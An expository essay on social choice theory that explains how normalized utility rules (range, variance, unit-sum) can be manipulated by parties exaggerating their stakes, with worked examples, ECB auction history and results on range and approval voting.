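# Exaggerating stakes when resources are shared by normalized preferences

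## Sharing resources by reported stakes

Groups whose members want different things often have to agree on one use of something they share, as heirs do with a house or states with a river. Social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies such decisions, has produced many rules for making them. Some use only each party's ranking of the options. Others also use the strength of each party's preferences, so that one party with a great deal to lose can outweigh several with little to gain. But each party has to report the strength of its own preferences, since nobody else can observe it directly, and a rule that gives weight to these reports rewards any party that can make its preferences sound strong.

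There is a strong case for taking the intensity of preferences into account. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example from the economist David Pearce in which a planner chooses between two alternatives, x and y, for five kindergarten children. Four of the children get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. Four children prefer x, so x would win a majority vote, but almost anyone would choose y. A majority vote leaves out each child's stake, which is the difference the decision makes to that child's utility.

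### Utilities and their missing unit

Suppose two parties, P and Q, share a fund and must choose one of three plans for spending it. (A party can be a person, a group or a value system, so long as it has preferences over the use of the resource.) Their true utilities are these:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Q | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are cardinal utilities, whose differences are meaningful but whose unit and zero are arbitrary. They are based on choices under risk. P's utility of 0.8 for B means that P is indifferent between B and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a party's preferences over gambles obey a few axioms of consistency, numbers of this kind represent them. The numbers are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying them all by the same positive number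 or adding the same constant to each does not change the preferences they describe. For example, P's utilities could also be 100, 90 and 50.

We can meaningfully compare differences in utility within one party. For example, P loses four times as much going from B to C as going from A to B. But as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, utility functions alone give no meaning to comparisons between parties, such as the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

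Any rule that adds utilities across parties has this problem. Adding the numbers in the table gives 1.7 for A, 1.8 for B and 0 for C, so B wins. If P writes the same preferences as 10, 8 and 0, the totals become 10.7, 9 and 0, and A wins. Changing a party's zero point doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every option's total equally. But when parties choose their own units, the outcome favors whoever reports the largest numbers. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, gives the extreme case from the division of goods, where an agent who reports the highest utilities for all the items would get all of them.

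### Three common scales

The usual remedy is normalization, which rescales each party's reported utilities so that some measure of their size is the same for everyone. Three measures matter most. Here u(x) is the utility a party reports for option x.

Range normalization puts each party's worst option at 0 and its best at 1:

r(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Variance normalization gives each party's utilities the same variance across the options. With m for the party's average utility and s for the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from m):

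v(x) = (u(x) − m) / s

Unit-sum normalization makes each party's values add up to the same total, usually 1. Since the zero of utility is arbitrary, one has to fix it first, and the worst option is a natural place:

w(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (sum over all options y of u(y) − u(worst))

Amartya Sen mentioned this last scale in 1970 to show that range normalization was not the only scale that looked fair. Aziz likens it to giving each voter one vote to spread over the alternatives. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour variance normalization, which they think comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. If a party is indifferent among all the options, any of the formulas would divide by zero. Such a party's report cannot affect the choice anyway, and the convention is to leave its values equal.

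The result also depends on which options are included in the normalization. In the example, nobody wants C, and it will never win. Yet removing C and applying range normalization to A and B alone makes P's utilities 1 and 0 and Q's 0 and 1, so the two plans tie. When losses were measured relative to C, Q's loss from A (0.3) was larger than P's loss from B (0.2). *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Kenneth Arrow with noticing in 1951 that range normalization is sensitive in this way to dominated alternatives, meaning options that everyone ranks below some other option.

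Peitler and Schlag show that one can defend normalizing utilities over either a narrow or a wide set of options. They require the group's ranking to be rational, to respect unanimous preferences and to ignore who holds which preferences. If one also ignores preferences over unavailable options, and relaxes the demand that the ranking stay the same when the menu shrinks, the only rule left adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the available menu. If one instead keeps the demand about shrinking menus and lets preferences over unavailable options count, the only rule left normalizes over every possible alternative. The two rules choose differently in the kindergarten example. When the menu contains only x and y, each child gives one a utility of 1 and the other 0, and x wins by 4 to 1. When the scale includes alternatives in which one of the other children dies, an extra toy counts for almost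 nothing and y wins.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also prefer a wide set, partly because a narrow one forces every party to have the same stake in every decision. A narrow set can also produce cycles across decisions, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. They concede that a wide set is much harder to apply, because you have to know roughly where an option falls among all the options that might ever arise.

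### Summing and equalizing

Once utilities are on a common scale, a group can use a summing rule, which picks the option with the highest total. With range normalization, this rule is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of the axioms behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. Range voting is the version used in elections, where each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1 and the candidate with the highest sum wins.

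For honest reports from P and Q, the three scales give these figures, rounded to two places:

| Scale | P's values for A, B, C | Q's values for A, B, C | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.7, 1, 0 | 1.7, 1.8, 0 |
| Variance | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 | 0.32, 1.03, −1.35 | 1.24, 1.50, −2.74 |
| Unit-sum | 0.56, 0.44, 0 | 0.41, 0.59, 0 | 0.97, 1.03, 0 |

B wins each time. The honest outcome of the running example is therefore B, worth 0.8 to P and 1 to Q.

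An equalizing rule gives every party the same fraction of what it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Gains are measured from a default, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose the default is C. Plan A then gives P all of its possible gain and Q 70% of its possible gain, while B gives P 80% and Q 100%. Neither plan gives equal fractions, but a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B does. P expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 of its possible gain, and Q expects 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88. Bargaining theorists call this rule the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

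The equal shares give a slightly lower total, 1.76 instead of 1.8. They also have a more theoretical drawback. Peitler and Schlag note that one cannot interpret the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the favourite of a group that itself obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The example shows why, because someone who maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its prizes.

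In return, the equalizing rule, unlike the summing rule, protects each party from ending up below the default. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise among agents with different values, Treutlein (2023) constructs a case with two players who each get 0 if they pursue their own ends. The joint plan with the highest normalized total gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second would do better to stay out. Treutlein uses variance normalization, but the players' ranges are also equal, so range normalization picks the same plan. He takes this as a reason to start from bargaining theory rather than from a normalized sum, though he ends up favouring the Nash bargaining solution, not the equalizing rule. The objection to the summing rule is strongest when parties are free to walk away and weaker when they are not, as with citizens under one government.

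These definitions apply to any kind of option. An option may be a plan for a resource that stays whole, such as the site of a reservoir, or a way of splitting the resource. If P and Q value money spent on each plan in proportion to the amount, they can replace the 40–60 lottery with a 40–60 division of the fund.

When the resources are separate goods, each possible allocation is an option. Suppose a party's value for an allocation is the sum of its values for the goods it receives. Its worst allocation gives it nothing and its best gives it everything, so if its values for the goods add up to 1, its values for the allocations run from 0 to 1. Unit-sum normalization over goods is then the same as range normalization over allocations. The summing rule gives each good to the party with the highest normalized value for it. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) analyses this procedure under the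 name "normalized utilitarian allocation".

### When a false report pays

So far P and Q have reported their utilities honestly. Normalization limits the size of the utilities they report but doesn't ensure that they are true. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* therefore treats reporting as a game in which the parties choose which utility functions to submit, and the relative utilitarian solution for those functions determines who gets what.

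A rule is manipulable if, in some situation, a party can get an outcome it truly prefers by reporting falsely rather than honestly. Gibbard (1973) used the same idea to define strategic voting in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. The summing rule with range normalization is manipulable. If P declares 1, 0.6 and 0 instead of its true values of 1, 0.8 and 0, the totals become 1.7, 1.6 and 0, and the choice moves from B to A. P's true utility rises from 0.8 to 1, and Q's falls from 1 to 0.7.

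A rule is strategy-proof if no party can ever gain by a false report, whatever the others report. Gibbard (1977) writes in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that such a rule "logically precludes anyone's advantageously misrepresenting his preferences." P's one successful lie shows that the summing rule is not strategy-proof. A strategy-proof rule is not necessarily fair. For example, a rule that always gave P its favourite plan would be strategy-proof, because P would get A by telling the truth and Q's report would not affect the outcome.

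So strict a standard may not be needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports the argument that a party often cannot exploit a chance to manipulate, because it would need detailed knowledge of the others' preferences and enough computing power to find its best lie. A weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, takes this limited knowledge into account. A rule meets it if honesty is best on average for each party, given its beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest.

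Suppose P thinks Q's utilities for plans A, B and C are equally likely to be 0.7, 1 and 0, as before, or 0, 0.3 and 1, and that a coin breaks ties. If P reports honestly, P gets plan B in both cases, worth 0.8. If P declares 0.6 for B, P gets plan A in the first case, but A and C tie at 1 in the second, so P averages 0.75. No other report beats 0.8 either, so with these beliefs P does best by telling the truth. The rule as a whole would have this property only if the same held for Q, and for every set of utilities that either party might have.

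### Theories cannot lie

Much of the philosophical work on normalization addresses a different problem, in which nobody reports anything. A person unsure which moral theory is true may want to give each theory some weight when deciding what to do. The theories take the place of the parties, and the person's confidence in each theory serves as its voting weight. Choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, replaces utility. The formal difficulty is the same because the theories' numbers have no shared unit.

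The reasons for normalizing differ somewhat between people and theories. Between people, the motive is often fairness. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention the "utility monster", someone whose preferences are so strong that they would determine every decision if preferences were summed without rescaling. They also mention the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. For theories, the more persuasive worry is fanaticism. Someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and give the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. Without rescaling, that 0.0001% would be enough to rule out nearly every lie, including one that saved billions of people.

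The difference between moral theories and real parties is sharper for incentives. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider a family of voting methods often praised for resisting strategic voting, but give that merit no weight when the voters are theories. The person deliberating already knows what each theory implies, so a theory's stated preferences can't differ from its true ones. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) say that theories "bargain" only in a metaphorical sense, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. P and Q, by contrast, are real parties with private knowledge of their own utilities, an interest in the outcome, and usually an observable default if they fail to agree.

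The arguments that a given scale gives everyone an equal say were developed mainly for moral theories, and they assume that the true utilities are known. They address which outcome would be right if P and Q reported honestly, but not what P will report once it has studied the rule. The incentive problem can also arise for moral theories, but only when someone with their own stake represents them, as delegates do in the imagined assembly philosophers call a moral parliament.

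## Ways to exaggerate: scale, shape and extreme options

To exaggerate its stakes, a party can change the scale of its report by multiplying all its numbers by the same factor. It can also change the shape by misreporting only the values of options between its best and worst. Or it can change the extremes, either by lying about its best or worst option or by getting a more extreme one added to the list. Normalization cancels changes of scale, but not changes of shape or extremes.

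### Scale

Without normalization, P can make its preferred plan win by multiplying its utilities by a large enough number. In the earlier example, multiplying by 10 was enough to make plan A win. But if Q multiplies its own utilities by 7, reporting 7 for B and 4.9 for A, B wins by 15 to 14.9. P then needs a multiplier above 10.5 to win again. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no party could gain by changing only its own. This game has none, because the losing party can always win by raising its multiplier again.

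Parties can also gain by exaggerating when a group divides a resource in proportion to claimed stakes. Claims of 1 and 1 give each party half, and claims of 9 and 1 give 90% and 10%. If P claims p and Q claims q, P's share is p/(p + q), which increases with p no matter how large p already is. A cap stops claims from rising indefinitely, but everyone then claims the cap. With a cap of 10, both parties claim 10 and get half each, whatever they really have at stake.

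Banks competed to exaggerate in this way in 1999 and 2000, when the European Central Bank (ECB) was lending to them every week at a fixed interest rate. When they asked for more in total than the ECB meant to lend, it gave each bank the same fraction of its bid. The banks were claiming amounts of money rather than utilities, but the arithmetic is the same. Nautz and Oechssler (1999), in *The repo auctions of the European Central Bank*, showed that these rules create a game without an equilibrium, and estimated that banks were requesting more than 25 times what they needed.

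Funaki, Shino and Uto (2019), in *Vulnerability of Fixed-Rate Funds-Supplying Operations to Overbidding*, model banks that bid for central bank funds. Each bank needs a certain amount and loses by getting either more or less. Honest bids are an equilibrium if the needs add up to no more than the funds on offer. If they add up to more, there is no equilibrium. Suppose the central bank offers 100 million and two banks need 60 million each. If both bid honestly, each gets 50 million. A bank that expects the other to stay at 60 million will bid 90 million, since it would then receive exactly 60 million. But if both bid 90 million, each still gets 50 million, and in the next round both bid 135 million. Bids grow by half every round, while each bank continues to receive 50 million.

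On 6 June 2000 banks bid for €8,491 billion, more than 100 times what the banking system needed, according to the ECB's *Bidding behaviour of counterparties in the Eurosystem's regular open market operations* (2001). A week earlier, they had received less than 1% of what they asked for. On 8 June the ECB decided to switch to auctions in which banks also bid on the interest rate. It attributed most of the growth in bids to expectations of higher rates, which made its fixed-rate loans cheap. In April 1999, when banks expected a rate cut, they had bid for only €67 billion, too little to meet their normal needs. Rate expectations may not explain all of the growth, though, because Funaki and colleagues relay the observation that the ratio of bids to funds climbed steadily whether or not those expectations changed.

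The escalating bids also changed how money was divided among banks. By May 2000, the three largest bidders of June 1999 had raised their bids almost fourfold but fallen to between 11th and 27th place. The three largest bidders of May 2000 had raised theirs 31-fold. A bank that overbid risked receiving more money than its collateral could cover, and the ECB suggests that banks with plenty of collateral could exaggerate more.

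The Bank of Japan has used much the same procedure since 2009 without bids exploding. One explanation is that money was so plentiful in Japan that banks hardly minded getting somewhat more or less than they wanted. Funaki and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory. Participants bid honestly when their needs were small but tended to overbid when they were large. Even with large needs, bids didn't explode if participants lost nothing from any amount within a wide enough band around their target. A calibration based on the estimated bidding behaviour suggested that the procedure was still vulnerable. The Japanese case doesn't reassure me much, since groups mostly need a sharing rule when the resource is scarce.

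Another way to stop the race to exaggerate is to give up proportional shares. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) studies retailers who order from a supplier that can't fill every order. Under proportional allocation there may be no equilibrium, and a retailer can then justify any order above its real need. Uniform allocation gives each retailer an equal share, but never more than it ordered, and the only equilibrium is for all retailers to order what they want. The drawback is that a retailer with an enormous need gets no more than one whose need is just above the equal share.

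Caps work differently under summing rules. When a summing rule assigns separate goods to whoever reports the highest value, *It's Not All Black and White* shows that claiming the cap for every good can help a party and never hurts it, so the party can lie this way without knowing anything about the others. When the group is choosing one plan, claiming the cap for everything would achieve nothing, so parties stretch their reports to fill the permitted range. With scores from 0 to 10 for plans A, B and C, P reports 10, 8 and 0, Q reports 7, 10 and 0, and B wins by 18 to 17. In effect, the parties have range-normalized their own reports. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, builds this stretching into the voting rule on the grounds that a voter who wanted the most influence would do it anyway.

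Normalization rescales every report automatically, so multiplying all of one's values by the same number, however large, has no effect. If P reports 10, 8 and 0 instead of 1, 0.8 and 0, range normalization turns the report back into 1, 0.8 and 0, because the factor of 10 cancels from the numerator and denominator. It also cancels in the variance and unit-sum formulas. Aziz lists protection against this kind of exaggeration among the usual reasons for normalizing.

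### Shape

Normalization fixes a zero and a unit for each report. With three options, this leaves one number free, the position of the middle option. With ten options, it leaves eight. A rule that also fixed these numbers would have no information about how strongly anyone preferred anything. With two options, no number is free, so a party has no shape to distort, and the summing rule becomes a majority vote, as it did for the kindergarten children.

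P's earlier lie, which lowered B from 0.8 to 0.6, was a change of shape. It works on all three scales:

| Scale | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| Variance | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Unit-sum | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The tipping point is also the same on each scale. If P declares exactly 0.7 for B, its report mirrors Q's, so the formulas rescale both by the same factor and A and B tie. If P declares less than 0.7, its favourite wins.

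The same lie works under the equalizing rule. With C as the default, P can raise the chance of A in the lottery from 40% to 57% by declaring a utility of 0.6 for B. P's true expected utility then rises from 0.88 to 0.91, and Q's falls to 0.83.

A party can distort the shape of its reported utility function even when everybody knows how it ranks the options. Kibris (2002) notes that in two-party bargaining under the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a party gains if its opponent is replaced by one with the same preferences but a more concave utility function. Such a function rises steeply at first and then flattens, as when a small share is nearly enough to satisfy someone. Suppose P and Q divide one unit of a resource, P's utility is its share x, and Q's is the square root of its own share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both the same fraction of their maximum utility, so x = √(1 − x),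 and P gets about 62%. Q would get more if it hid how easily it is satisfied by reporting a less concave function.

Changes of shape are riskier than changes of scale. Under unit-sum normalization over goods, a party can raise its claim on one good only by lowering its claim on another. *It's Not All Black and White* shows that with three or more goods, every lie that could help a party could also hurt it, depending on what the others report. But knowing just one other party's report can remove the risk. Say P values three goods at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and learns that R has reported 0, 0.5 and 0.5. P cannot win the second or third good by reporting honestly, so it can safely claim 1 for the first and 0 for the rest. If a third party has reported 0.6 for the first good, P wins that good by lying.

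A liar who knows everything about an honest opponent can do much better. *Lying in negotiations* points out that such a liar can get any outcome the bargaining rule would choose for the opponent and some possible partner, by reporting that partner's utilities. The agreed rule then only determines which outcomes the liar can choose from. The post suggests keeping one's utilities private, or bargaining with many parties at once so that no single false report exploits them all.

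But lies about the shape of a utility function don't have to escalate forever. Sobel studies parties who divide several commodities by relative utilitarianism and may report any increasing, concave utility function. He proves that this game has equilibria, including some that produce divisions that would arise if everyone had the same income and bought goods at prices that balanced supply and demand. Under some conditions, these are the only equilibrium outcomes in which parties don't randomize their reports. Many people would call such a division fair, even though the reports behind it may be false.

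### Extreme options under a summing rule

Under range normalization, widening the distance between a party's best and worst options shrinks all the other differences in its normalized report. Suppose the list includes a fourth plan, D, and P claims to value it at −4. P's range grows from 1 to 5, and the normalized gap between A and B shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. Rating D at 5 would shrink the gap just as much, but would also give D a full point from P. A party that really feels strongly about D therefore has a reason to hide that feeling.

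P can also use this effect against Q. Suppose P tables plan D, which Q truly dreads at −4 and P rates at 0. Both parties report honestly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.94 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Q's gap between A and B has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.06, and A wins. P has not lied, and nobody wanted D. Any plan that Q rated below −0.5 would have been enough to make A win. The trick also works with the other two scales. With variance normalization, for example, P's gap is 0.44 and Q's is 0.15.

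Q can retaliate by proposing a plan that P dreads at −4 and Q rates at 0. B then wins again, by 1.96 to 1.94, and the two parties end up competing to find options the other dreads instead of exaggerating their claims. Q can also pretend not to mind D, so P's manoeuvre, though honest, gives Q a reason to lie. If Q declares 0 for D, its normalized report goes back to 0.7, 1 and 0 for the original plans, and B wins by 1.8 to 1.7.

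Hiding a dread can go badly wrong, though. Suppose two more parties join. R wants only D and gives everything else 0, while S rates C at 1, D at 0.9 and the others at 0. If Q is honest about D, A wins with 1.94 and D comes second with 1.9. If Q hides its dread, A falls to 1.7, B gets 1.8 and D wins, so Q gets −4 instead of 0.7.

According to Dhillon and Mertens, we can only say that one person prefers one option to another more strongly than someone else does by comparing both options to further alternatives. The result of any rule that weighs preference strength must then depend on those alternatives, so the rule can't ignore D, although it would be nice if it could.

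Elections have the same problem. In an example from Menton, 15 voters score three candidates from 0 to 2. Seven voters give a, b and c scores of 2, 0 and 0, four give 0, 2 and 0, and four give 0, 1 and 2. Candidate a wins with 14 points against 12 for b and 8 for c. If c withdraws, normalization raises the last four voters' scores for b from 1 to 2, and b wins by 16 to 14.

Menton proves that an organizer can never make a chosen candidate win an ordinary range vote by adding other candidates, but can sometimes do so when the rule normalizes the votes. He is reassured that finding the right additions is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection to groups with a handful of options, where an organizer can check each one by hand. Ordinary range voting is also somewhat less secure than this proof suggests, because it depends on voters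 leaving their scores alone when the list changes, and Menton himself says that a voter seeking the most influence would stretch them.

### Extreme options under an equalizing rule

Under an equalizing rule, a party can gain by exaggerating its best case. Suppose P and Q divide one unit of a resource and each values its share in proportion to its size. If both report honestly, each gets half. If P falsely claims that some other option would be worth twice as much to it as the whole unit, its best case counts as 2 instead of 1. A share of x then counts as only x/2 of P's best case, while Q's share still counts as 1 − x. Setting x/2 = 1 − x gives P two thirds.

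If P inflates its best case to k and Q inflates its own to m, P's share becomes k/(k + m). This is the formula for dividing in proportion to claims, so each party again has a reason to keep raising its claim, which normalization was meant to prevent.

Exaggerating the worst case has the opposite effect. If the group measures gains from each party's worst option, and P claims that some option is worth −1 to it, a share of x seems to give P (x + 1)/2 of its possible gain. Setting this equal to the other party's gain, 1 − x, leaves P with one third. If the group measures gains from a fixed default, the claim has no effect. Whether overstating helps depends on the rule and on which end of the scale a party stretches. A party benefits from seeming hard to satisfy under an equalizing rule, and from seeming to care only about the choice at hand under a range-normalized summing rule.

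P risks getting the option it falsely praised. Suppose this option, again called D, is worthless to P and no better than the default for Q. A coin toss between D and giving Q the whole unit offers each party half of its reported best case, while dividing the unit offers each only a third. The equalizing rule therefore picks the coin toss, and P gets nothing of value whichever way it lands. The lie is safe only if Q dislikes D enough for the rule to avoid it. In this example, Q would have to lose more from D than it would gain from the whole unit.

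Armstrong (2013) generalizes this in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*. A party that knows the other's preferences can force any outcome that both prefer to the default. It does this by understating how much it values every other acceptable outcome and claiming to place a high value on something the other party hates, which keeps its declared best case high. In the running example, P declares 0.7 for A, 0 for B and 1 for a plan that Q hates. Plan A now seems to give each party 70% of its best case, and no lottery offers both of them more. P gets A for certain, which is worth 1 to it instead of 0.88, and Q may well think the deal was fair. If both parties lie like this, Armstrong expects them to usually end up with the default.

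The room for this lie depends on how the group defines a best case. The standard definition of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution counts only outcomes that leave the other party no worse off than the default. This removes the safe version of the lie when P and Q divide one unit. If Q hates D enough for the rule to avoid it, D no longer raises P's best case, and if Q hates it less, P may get D. But the definition doesn't protect Q in the running example, where P can praise a plan that leaves Q exactly at the default.

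### Closing the list before anyone reports

One defence is to fix the list of options before the parties submit their reports, so that P can't propose D in response to what Q has said. But if P already knows what Q fears, it can argue for including D while the group is drawing up the list. The defence works better if someone without a stake draws up the list, or if the parties agree on it before they know which decisions they will face.

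Normalizing over a wide set of options goes further in this direction. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours using the expected spread of utilities across all the menus that might arise, weighted by how likely each menu seemed at the outset. Tabling D on the day of the decision would then not change anyone's scale. But many of the options that set the scale will never be available. A party can lie about extreme options of this kind without any risk of getting them, whereas on a short list of real options it risks being taken at its word.

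A closed list also makes it hard to handle good ideas that come late. The group could admit a new plan and score it on the old scale, so that Q gives D −4 and B still wins by 1.8 to 1.7. But Q could also write −400, or P could write 400 for a late plan it liked, so claims would again be uncapped. If the group limits scores for new plans to between 0 and 1, Q's dread of D counts for no more than its dislike of C, and D could win even though it would hurt Q far more than C would. Refusing all late plans avoids both problems, but the group then loses any better plan that someone thinks of later.

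## Range normalization and all-or-nothing reports

When P understated B to make A win, it knew Q's report, so it knew that any value below 0.7 would work. A party that doesn't know the others' reports has no such threshold to aim for. Under range normalization, its best strategy is usually to distort its report as much as the rule allows, by giving every option either 0 or 1.

### What a small report can change

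Suppose P is one of many parties, so that its report is small compared with its uncertainty about everyone else's totals. The report then matters only when two options are almost level at the top. Write u(x) for P's true utility for option x and v(x) for the value it reports. If x and y are almost level, the chance that P's report tips the choice from y to x is proportional to v(x) − v(y), the margin the report adds. The change is worth u(x) − u(y) to P. If every pair of options is equally likely to be level at the top, P's expected gain from its report is proportional to

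sum over all pairs x, y of (v(x) − v(y)) × (u(x) − u(y))

With k options whose average utility is m, this multiplies out to

k × (sum over all options x of (u(x) − m) × v(x))

Each reported value v(x) is multiplied by a fixed number, the option's true utility minus P's average. Raising v(x) therefore always helps P if the option is above the average and hurts P if it is below. If each value can be anything from 0 to 1, P does best by reporting 1 for every option above the average and 0 for every option below it. That report already runs from 0 to 1, so range normalization doesn't change it.

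P's true utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 have an average of 0.6, so the multipliers are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6:

| P's report for A, B, C | Sum of multiplier × report |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 (honest) | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |

When P doesn't know Q's report, it should therefore overstate how much it likes B, the opposite of the lie that worked when it did know. If P reported honestly, it would lose about 7% of the possible gain. Q's average is 0.57, so the same reasoning leads Q to report 1, 1 and 0 as well. A and B then tie at 2 each, so the reports only rule out C.

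Under unit-sum normalization, where P's values add up to 1, the sum in the formula is a weighted average of P's utilities, with the reported values as weights, minus the constant m. It is highest when all the weight is on P's favourite. P reports 1, 0 and 0, for a sum of 0.40, while its honest report of 0.56, 0.44 and 0 gives 0.31. Honesty now costs P 22% of the possible gain. (Under a limit on variance, by contrast, the same formula makes the honest report best.)

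### When a party knows the contenders

Parties often have some idea which options could win. The formula can account for this by weighting each pair of options by its chance of tying for first. The multiplier for x becomes the sum, over every other option y, of that chance times u(x) − u(y). It is still a fixed number, so the best value for x is still 0 or 1, unless the multiplier is zero. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, proves this for elections in which near-ties among three or more candidates are negligibly rare and a voter's chance of breaking a tie is proportional to the difference between the two scores.

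If P knows that the contest is between A and B, P reports 1, 0 and 0. If Q honestly reports 0.7, 1 and 0, A beats B by 1.7 to 1. P no longer needs to know Q's exact figure for A, because A wins whenever that figure is above 0.

If Q responds in kind by reporting 0, 1 and 0, A and B tie at 1 each and a coin toss decides. Neither party can then do better by changing its report. The honest reports showed that Q would lose 0.3 from A and P only 0.2 from B, but the new reports leave out these amounts.

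In a larger group, losing this information can change the winner. Suppose 11 parties have P's utilities and 9 have Q's. If everyone is honest, B wins 17.8 to 17.3. If everyone treats the choice as a contest between A and B, A wins 11 to 9, as it would in a majority vote.

When every party reports only 0s and 1s, a rule that sums the reports works like approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. Dhillon and Mertens expected relative utilitarianism to turn into approval voting in this way, except perhaps in very small groups.

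All-or-nothing reports can also misstate a party's ranking. Smith shows that a range voter never needs to score a favourite below the maximum, and that with three candidates nobody needs to reverse a preference. With four, reversing one can help the voter. For example, a voter might expect two liberals to tie with each other and two conservatives to tie with each other, without knowing which pair will lead. The voter's ballot can then only decide the contests within the pairs. The best ballot gives 1 to the better liberal and the better conservative and 0 to the other two, even if the voter prefers both liberals to both conservatives. Smith's simulations suggest that such cases are rare and seldom affect the result.

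### Nuance in large elections

In *Preference intensity representation*, Nuñez and Laslier (2014) study whether strategic voters gain anything from being able to express nuanced opinions. They consider rules that add up points, and call a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between candidates and is not a mixture of other ballots that the rule allows. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ballot 10, 8, 0 is not extremal, because it equals 80% of the ballot 10, 10, 0 plus 20% of the ballot 10, 0, 0. The extremal ballots on this scale contain only 0s and 10s, with at least one of each.

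They prove that two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections. Every equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners. Range voting on any scale with a finite number of steps is therefore equivalent to approval voting. Cumulative voting, which gives each voter a fixed number of points to spread over the candidates, is equivalent to plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate.

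The proof uses the same linearity as the gain formula. Suppose some voters cast 10, 8, 0 in equilibrium. To them, that ballot is worth 80% of the value of 10, 10, 0 plus 20% of the value of 10, 0, 0. If one of these two extremal ballots were better than the other, the voters would switch to it, so all three ballots must be equally good. Now let 80% of these voters cast 10, 10, 0 and 20% cast 10, 0, 0. The expected totals stay the same, so nobody else has a reason to change. The theorem implies that the same candidates could win if everyone exaggerated, but it doesn't predict that everyone will.

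The cumulative voting result is worrying for unit-sum normalization, which also gives each party a fixed total to spread. Nuñez and Laslier show that, in some equilibrium, cumulative voting can elect any candidate except one who would lose a head-to-head majority vote against every other candidate. Voters who expect a two-way race put all their points on one of the two front-runners, which makes the expectation come true. A widely liked third candidate can then lose because nobody expects them to win.

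### Moderation in small groups

The equivalence fails in small electorates, where a single ballot can change the totals a lot. Smith gives an example with three voters. You value candidates A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, and you know that the other two voters' combined scores for them are either (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2), but not which. The table shows who wins in each case. The averages assume both cases are equally likely.

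| Your ballot | Winner in the first case | Winner in the second case | Your average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A | C | 5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | B | B | 5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | A | B | 7.5 |

The honest ballot, (1, 0.5, 0), is strictly better than every all-or-nothing ballot. It is not the only best ballot, because any score for B between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same winners. The example also works under range normalization, because the other two voters could have reported (1, 0.1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) in the first case, and (0, 1, 0.2) and (0, 0.1, 1) in the second.

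Giving B points here helps B beat C, which benefits the voter, but also helps B beat A, which harms the voter. In a large election, the chance of each grows steadily with the score, so if the first tenth of a point is worth giving, so is the last. With three voters, the whole benefit arrives when the score passes 0.1 and the whole harm when it passes 0.9, so a score between the two gets the benefit without the harm.

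Even with few voters, this effect arises only if a voter is uncertain how the others will vote. Smith notes that a voter who knows all the other ballots can always do best with an all-or-nothing ballot, giving 1 to the best candidate who can still win and to anyone better, and 0 to the rest. In a seven-voter equilibrium that Nuñez and Laslier construct, the uncertainty comes from one voter who chooses at random among three ballots. Two others, who value their first, second and third choices at 6, 1 and 0, do best by giving their second choice 1 point out of a possible 2. If ties are broken by lot, this ballot is worth about 1.11 to each of them, compared with 1 for a ballot that gives the second choice either 0 or 2.

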